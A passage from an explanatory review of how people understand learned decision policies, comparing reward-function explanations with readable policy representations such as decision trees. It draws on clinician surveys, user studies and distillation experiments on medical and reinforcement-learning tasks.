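Pace and colleagues followed a similar procedure with five practising clinicians in the UK, who also did not know which method was the researchers' own. The clinicians scored each representation out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process.

| Representation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision tree that ignores the patient's history | 9.3 |
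| POETREE's trees, which change with the patient's history | 8.3 |
| INTERPOLE's decision boundaries | 7.3 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 |

Pace and colleagues included two IRL methods when they compared accuracy, but the clinicians scored only direct descriptions of a policy. The survey therefore can't show whether any of these descriptions is easier to understand than a reward function.

The neural network was always unlikely to do well, because Pace and colleagues illustrated it with a table that gave eight unexplained decimals for the patient's history at every visit. The ordinary tree's score is more interesting, because that tree is very clear but represents a doctor who ignores what happened at earlier visits. The clinicians rated how easily they could follow each representation, and they could not tell from the pictures how closely each one matched real decisions.

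The clinicians' comments help explain the ranking. They found the flow chart most similar to their own approach of eliminating possible diagnoses, tests and treatments one at a time. They thought the triangle could mislead because it puts normal functioning next to dementia, when patients usually pass through mild impairment before dementia. (One of the nine clinicians in the earlier survey had made the same point.) They also found it unclear how new observations moved a patient across the triangle.

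Pace and colleagues report one comment about rewards. The clinicians liked seeing the value of a test or treatment expressed as the expected change in the patient, and said that reward functions and belief updates represent medical thinking less faithfully. The comment counts against INTERPOLE as well as IRL, since belief updates are half of INTERPOLE's model. It also suggests that clinicians want to know what a doctor expected an action to achieve, which neither a list of rewards nor a set of thresholds shows.

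### Inferring a goal or copying similar cases

A better test of understanding is to ask people what an agent will do next. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) did this with 147 people recruited online. Participants saw a few examples of an agent's behaviour and predicted its actions in nine new situations. They received no explanation in words or numbers, so the study shows how people make sense of behaviour for themselves.

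People could approach this task in two ways. They could work out what the agent wanted and then plan as if they were the agent, as in IRL. Or they could find the most similar example and assume that the agent would do the same again, as in imitation learning. Lage and colleagues wrote a program for each approach to choose the examples. The IRL program picked short paths that ruled out as many wrong rewards as possible. The imitation program picked separate cases that made the predictions for the remaining cases as accurate as possible. Each participant saw one kind of example.

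Some participants predicted an agent's moves on a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles. Each colour had a fixed reward, from −100 to 100, and the researchers told participants that the agent navigated only by colour. Others predicted treatments in a simulation of HIV, where an agent used six blood measurements to decide which of two drugs to give, if any. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge wouldn't help.

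Afterwards, the participants described how they had made their predictions, and the researchers sorted the descriptions.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described copying similar cases | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a goal | 1 person of 72 | 27% |
| Correct predictions, with examples chosen for copying | 45% | 38% |
| Correct predictions, with examples chosen for inferring rewards | 33% | 37% |
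| Correct predictions by guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, nearly everyone who gave a clear description had copied, and people did significantly better with examples chosen for copying. The examples chosen for inferring the reward did contain enough information to do so, since a program that inferred it from them got 78% of the test questions right. But a person who guessed that the agent was rewarded for lowering a certain blood measurement would still have needed to know how each drug affected it. Lage and colleagues chose this task partly because they expected its complicated dynamics to discourage people from reasoning about rewards.

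On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, but people's own strategies apparently did. The 20 participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of moves correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. One successful strategy was to notice that the agent "seems to be always working towards a blue square" and take the simplest path to one. When the whole map is visible, knowing the goal is nearly enough to predict the next move.

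The gap between 66% and 27% may overstate the benefit of thinking about goals. People chose their own strategies, and those who paid more attention could have been more likely both to notice the goal and to describe it clearly afterwards. The other 42 participants wrote descriptions too vague to classify. The overall averages imply that they got about 27% right, the same as the copiers and not much better than guessing. Most people therefore did not work out the agent's goal, even with the whole map in view. Some believed it was heading for the centre of the screen, despite the instructions about colour.

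These results fit the view that people explain behaviour by goals when they can easily plan towards those goals themselves. They also support the complaint that rewards explain behaviour too indirectly in settings like medicine. Someone given a doctor's reward function no longer has to infer it, but still has to do the planning that almost nobody attempted in the HIV task. However, the participants were not medical experts, and an HIV specialist would know what the drugs do.

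### Judging what an agent cares about

Predicting actions is an action-level task, and explaining rewards might help people more with a task-level one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), participants had to judge the priorities of three simulated motorway drivers. The drivers' reward functions gave different weights to changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. A typical question was whether a driver cared more about speed or about changing lanes.

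Every participant watched four scenes per driver. One group got no further explanation. Another saw videos that also showed where the car would have gone if the driver had begun with its second-best action. A third group saw a reward decomposition, a chart with one bar for each part of the reward the driver expected to collect after its chosen action. The fourth group saw both the videos and the bars. In a smaller study, each participant tried all three types of explanation.

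| Explanation | Correct answers, separate groups (115 people) | Correct answers, same people (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

(These are the numbers of people analysed. The researchers recruited 147 and 50, and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously quickly.)

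The bars and the videos did not differ significantly in either study, while the combination was significantly better than each alone. Only the combination scored above 50%, which is what guessing would score if every question had two possible answers, as in the example Amitai and colleagues give. They nevertheless say that the videos and the bars were both better than guessing.

People who could see a driver's expected rewards may have got most of the questions about its priorities wrong because the bars show expected totals, not weights. Suppose a driver gets 1 point for each moment at high speed and 8 for each moment in the right-hand lane. If it expects 40 moments at high speed and 4 in the right-hand lane, the bar for speed is 40 and the bar for the lane is 32. A reader could easily conclude that this driver cares more about speed, even though it values a moment in the lane eight times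 as much.

The combination may have helped because the videos showed how much fast driving and lane-changing each bar represented. However, the graph in the combined version also included bars for the alternative action, which the version with bars alone apparently lacked. Some of the improvement could have come from those extra bars, because seeing what the driver gave up by choosing one action over another helps people infer its priorities.

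Amitai and colleagues also asked the 49 participants in the smaller study to rank the explanations. Twenty-eight people ranked the videos first, although the videos led to the fewest correct answers. The combination led to the most correct answers, but 26 people ranked it last. One found it "too confusing". Ratings of confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the formats. This is a serious problem for the two surveys of clinicians, which relied entirely on preferences and ratings. The seven clinicians who preferred decision boundaries may well have understood them better, but we can't conclude that from their preference.

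Anderson and colleagues (2019) had found a similar result in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, some saw maps of which parts of the screen most affected its choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Information about expected rewards seems most useful alongside something that connects it to particular situations.

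### Stating the reward outright

None of these participants saw the reward function itself. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a wide range of ways to explain a reward, including stating it directly, and tested how well people understood the reward. Stating it directly worked well for both simple and complicated rewards.

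But people found rewards with more features harder to understand and more work to take in. Giving people all or nearly all of the information also increased their workload. The most effective alternative to a direct statement was an abstraction, which replaces many details with a few broader ideas. For a complicated reward, abstractions reduced the workload and people rated them more favourably. A hospital might do better to tell a reviewer that a doctor puts the patient's comfort before speed of diagnosis than to list weights for 20 symptoms and side effects.

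These findings favour task-level explanations, but the objection that such explanations are indirect still stands, because a reviewer who can state a doctor's weights may still not know when the doctor will stop testing.

### One action or a whole strategy

People may also want to know about more than a single decision. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 people pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster. Each explanation covered either only the agent's next move or its route and the outcomes expected along it. Some compared the agent's plan with an alternative, such as going right until it hit a wall and then going up.

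Participants picked the more helpful explanation in each pair and then reported which properties had influenced their choice. They tended to favour explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial.

This preference for a strategy over a single action doesn't show that people prefer rewards to policies, because all the explanations described actions and their expected consequences, and none presented a reward function. A policy written as a complete set of decision boundaries also describes a whole strategy. The study does suggest that a reviewer would want more than "the doctor tested because the probability was 60%", and might welcome the full rule and what the doctor expected to happen.

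How a policy is presented also affects how well people understand it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about a team of agents using two kinds of summary, one that put a separate graph for each agent side by side and one that the researchers designed. People answered more questions correctly with the researchers' summary when the answers depended on how the agents coordinated their tasks. Both summaries described policies, so a poor result for one readable policy would not show that policies in general are hard to understand.

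### Different formats for different questions

The experiments suggest that the better kind of explanation depends on the question. If a reviewer wants to know whether a doctor will order another test at a probability of 60%, a threshold gives the answer at once. A reward function works nearly as well only when the planning is easy, as it was for people who spotted the blue square. If the reviewer wants to know whether the doctor takes mistakes seriously enough, it is probably best to state the reward, in broad terms if it has many parts. To explain why the doctor chose one action over another, it seems helpful to show the expected consequences of both, particularly together with the rewards.

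This division rests partly on inference, because no experiment has given one group a reward function and another a policy and then tested both on the same questions. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run using the doctor example. One group would learn the doctor's reward function and the test's error rate, and the other would learn the doctor's two thresholds. Both groups would then predict the doctor's next action for several patients, judge which outcomes the doctor would consider worse, and predict what would happen if the hospital bought a better test.

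The threshold group should do much better than the reward group on the first task but have trouble with the second. The third task is harder to predict, because few people in the reward group are likely to do the calculation it requires.

Researchers have also tested how well explanations help people find or fix a fault. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 participants tried to identify what had caused an agent to do something unexpected. The study compared an explanation with no explanation, so it doesn't show whether explaining rewards or explaining policies works better, but the same task could be used to compare them.

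Explanations can also help people teach robots. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a machine more efficiently if they can see where it has misunderstood what they want. Task-level explanations suit this purpose because the teacher is trying to correct the machine's reward function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to measure the benefit with a real robot arm. A person gives the robot corrective demonstrations, either after watching it move or after an explanation of which features of the task it is unsure about. The researchers then use IRL to infer a reward from each person's demonstrations and check how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward. This tests whether the explanation helped people teach the robot, rather than whether they liked it.

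## Whether direct descriptions lose accuracy

A policy has to be fairly simple for a person to read it, and a simple policy may predict badly. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that readable policies often match actions less well than black boxes do, but report that their own method does not lose accuracy in this way. Hüyük and colleagues report the same of theirs.

### How to score a prediction

Both papers use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. If a model predicts an 80% chance that a doctor will order a brain scan, it scores 0.04 if the doctor orders it and 0.64 if not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

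They also use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC area. This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen visit with a scan than to a randomly chosen visit without one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose doctors order a scan at 75% of visits, and a model predicts a 52% chance of a scan at each of those visits and 51% at every other visit. Its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that predicts 75% at every visit doesn't rank the visits at all, yet it has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.19.

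A model can also predict actions well while being wrong about the reasons for them. Researchers can check the reasons with a simulated doctor, because they know its true beliefs and policy. Hüyük and colleagues report the *belief mismatch*, which is how far the inferred beliefs are from the doctor's, and the *policy mismatch*, which is how far the inferred action probabilities are from the doctor's. The *stopping-time error* is the difference between when the model predicts the doctor will stop testing and when the doctor does.

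### Two sets of results for the same scans

Hüyük and colleagues compared INTERPOLE with several other methods on the Alzheimer's records. The most relevant is offline IRL, which infers a reward function and the doctor's beliefs together from the records alone. Pace and colleagues later reran both methods on almost exactly the same patients, with a similar set-up.

| | Brier score (Hüyük and colleagues) | ROC area (Hüyük and colleagues) | Brier score (Pace and colleagues) | ROC area (Pace and colleagues) |
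|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Offline IRL | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

INTERPOLE had the higher ROC area in its creators' paper, but in the rerun it ranked visits worse than guessing would. But the rerun's margins of error are wide. Pace and colleagues averaged five runs with different starting points and different splits of the data, and give standard errors of 0.04 for INTERPOLE and 0.06 for offline IRL. The gap of 0.10 between the two is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. POETREE's lead over offline IRL, 0.62 to 0.54, could easily be due to chance too.

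Pace and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the visits to which a model assigns the highest probability of a scan usually did include one. Offline IRL scored 0.83, POETREE 0.82 and INTERPOLE 0.75. POETREE scored 0.84 when it started from a published guideline instead of a random tree. The standard error for offline IRL is 0.04, so these differences don't establish an order either.

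The Brier scores are the only evidence that consistently favours INTERPOLE over IRL, and they may be weak evidence about rewards. One version of POETREE matched 75% of the doctors' actions with an ROC area of 0.52. That area is close to chance, so the model could be right that often only if about three quarters of the decisions were the same. Giving the most common decision a 75% probability at every visit would then score about 0.19, which is no worse than INTERPOLE in the rerun and close to POETREE's 0.18. Offline IRL scored 0.23 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%.

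The way Hüyük and colleagues fitted the rewards could explain this. They started every reward very close to zero and then tried about 1,000 random changes, roughly half of them to the rewards, with a typical size of 0.001. These steps would usually move a reward by only two or three hundredths in total. With rewards this small, an agent would barely prefer one action over the other, so the model would give both a probability near 50% even if it ranked the visits sensibly. A longer search, or rescaling the predictions, might have closed much of the gap.

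These results give no good reason to think that describing the policy directly lowers or raises accuracy. No method predicted the scans well, which fits Matsson and colleagues' suggestion that institutions and doctors differ in their habits.

### Simulated doctors

The simulations produced a much larger difference. Hüyük and colleagues simulated 100 patients of a doctor who knows the test's error rates and 1,000 patients of one who overrates the test.

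| Simulated doctor | Policy mismatch, INTERPOLE (thousandths) | Policy mismatch, offline IRL (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Overrates the test | 1.8 | 62.8 |

For the well-informed doctor, both methods have a small mismatch, and their stopping-time errors are nearly equal. This is a respectable result for IRL, because the researchers generated both doctors' behaviour with INTERPOLE's formula. They put the mean for testing at 50% confidence and the means for the two final decisions at 130%, which places the boundaries at 90%, and they set η to 10. INTERPOLE could therefore reproduce the true policy exactly, while IRL had to find a reward function that led to similar behaviour. A fairer comparison would add a doctor who plans from a reward function, but the researchers did not simulate one.

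For the doctor who overrates the test, offline IRL's mismatch is about 35 times INTERPOLE's. Offline IRL can in principle infer false beliefs, but its search drew new error rates for the test from the range that the test results alone made plausible. With 1,000 patients, that range would be narrow and close to the true rate of 40%, so the search would hardly ever try the 20% this doctor believed. The failure probably comes from this shortcut rather than from the use of rewards. Wu and colleagues searched for rewards and false beliefs together, and recovered both for their simulated animal.

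The same simulation shows that a method can predict the doctor's decisions well and still be wrong about her confidence threshold, which is how sure she needs to be before she stops testing. INTERPOLE estimated the threshold at about 90%, and the model-based imitation method that relied on the test's real error rates estimated it at about 70%. Both correctly predict that she will usually stop after two negative results, so scoring them only on patients with those results would show little difference, even though one estimate is wrong by about 20 percentage points.

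Pace and colleagues simulated a doctor who saw 1,000 patients over nine visits and treated anyone with a recent positive test. They added ten measurements that the doctor ignored. They also tested the methods on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 patients in intensive care.

| Method | ROC area, simulated doctor | Brier score, simulated doctor | ROC area, antibiotics | Brier score, antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
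| POETREE | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Decision tree that ignores history | not tested | not tested | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Much as the other simulation favoured INTERPOLE, this one favours POETREE, because the doctor's rule is awkward to express through beliefs. With real patients, INTERPOLE was only slightly behind POETREE, and the neural network had the best Brier score.

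Pace and colleagues did not run an IRL method on either of these datasets. The nearest comparison is the reward-based method of Bica and colleagues, which matched 83% of antibiotic decisions in a larger group of intensive-care patients, compared with 79.9% for POETREE. Because the patients differed, this doesn't show that rewards predict better, but it does suggest that a reward-based method need not predict worse.

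### What readers see is less accurate

POETREE's scores are for the soft tree, but readers see a simplified version with one measurement per fork. Simplifying the tree reduced the share of matched antibiotic decisions from 79.9% to 75.9%, and the ROC area for brain scans from 0.62 to 0.59. Pace and colleagues tried adjusting each threshold using the model's predicted values for the other measurements, but this raised the antibiotics figure only to 76.0%. They also trained a tree in which each fork has a separate threshold for every measurement, and a patient must pass all of them to go right. Its ROC area for the scans was 0.56, slightly below the simplified tree's.

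The loss in accuracy grows with the number of measurements, because the simplified fork discards more of them. On a version of the simulated task with 15 measurements, penalising large weights during training lowered the soft tree's accuracy by 0.7% but raised the simplified tree's accuracy by 5%.

A patient's history matters more than any of this. Pace and colleagues compared four ways of giving a decision tree access to that history, and asked their five clinicians to rate how understandable each was.

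| How the tree uses the patient's history | Clinicians' score out of ten | Precision–recall area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.3 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| One tree makes the decision and summarises the history (POETREE) | 8.3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| A second tree summarises the history | 6.3 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| A neural network summarises the history | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Ignoring history makes a tree slightly easier to read but much less accurate. Replacing POETREE's summary of the history with a neural network's raises each measure of accuracy by only 0.01 and lowers the readability score by more than three points. Accuracy and readability do trade off, but POETREE achieves most of the accuracy with a fairly small loss of readability.

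Matsson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more patients and harder decisions. In two of their four datasets, both from intensive care, doctors had 25 possible actions. Readable models that learned their own summaries of history, including POETREE's kind of tree, predicted about as well as neural networks on all four datasets, while readable models that ignored history did substantially worse. But models with similar average scores made different kinds of errors, at different stages of treatment. A model with a good average score could therefore still be a poor guide to the decision a reviewer wants to understand.

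### Turning trained agents into readable programs

Medical datasets are small and noisy, and nobody knows the doctors' real policies. Researchers who study artificial agents can avoid these problems because they can run an agent as often as they like. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) took neural networks that other people had trained on simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, and taught simpler policies to imitate them, a method called *distillation*. They produced about 40,000 policies of four types: decision trees, trees whose forks combine several measurements, weighted sums, and very small neural networks.

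They measured readability without asking any people. They started from *simulatability*, the idea that a person understands a policy if they can work through it by hand. They estimated the effort of working out a single decision by the time a computer takes to choose one action, and the effort of reading the whole policy by the program's size in bytes. A large tree can take much more effort to read in full than to use for one decision, because each decision follows only one path through it.

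Before taking these measurements, the researchers had to "unfold" every policy into plain Python code that does one operation at a time. Otherwise, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, because efficient software hides the extra work that larger policies require. After unfolding, trees were more readable than neural networks by the first measure, but small neural networks could be more readable by the second.

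Neither measure shows whether a person understands the policy. One unfolded policy for a car that has to climb a hill calculates three sums and takes the action with the largest. The first sum is 0.969 times the car's position, minus 30.83 times its speed, plus 0.575. The program is short and quick to run, and anyone with a calculator could predict the car's next action, but few people could say what the car is doing or why.

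The best type of policy depended on the task. Small neural networks matched the original agents most often on the simple control problems, and trees did so most often on the Atari games. Nearly all the simple control problems had a readable policy as good as the original. On the robots and Atari games, the distilled policies were worse on average, though some still solved the task. No distilled policy could play Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers. Simplifying a policy sometimes improved its score, perhaps because a simpler policy is less likely to copy the original's quirks.

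The training method also mattered. Plain behavioural cloning did worse than DAgger, in which the student acts for itself and the researchers look up what the original agent would have done in each situation the student reaches. An analyst with old medical records can't use DAgger, because the doctors aren't available to say what they would have done for patients they never saw. Readable copies of doctors may therefore lose more accuracy than readable copies of artificial agents.

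In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled similar agents into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Original neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
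| Running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for a person to understand, so they removed branches and tested the agent again after each cut. On a version of the landing task with finer controls, the neural network scored 262 and the full tree scored 237. A tree with 126 leaves scored 164, but one with 32 leaves scored 206, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. Scores varied so much between landings that the drop and recovery may be due to chance. Matsson and colleagues thought that about 30 leaves might already be too many for a person to understand as a whole. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents a way of writing scheduling policies as programs, describes the same trade-off, in that deeper programs can perform better but are harder to understand. Its experiments stop at a depth of four.

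Some of the loss may come from imitation itself. *SPOT* (2025), which describes a method for finding good decision-tree policies, notes that optimising a tree directly for the task can work better than training it to copy a complicated policy. This helps an engineer who wants a readable agent, but not someone who wants to understand an existing one. The tree that lands the spacecraft much better than its neural network must behave differently from the network, so it can't describe the network accurately.
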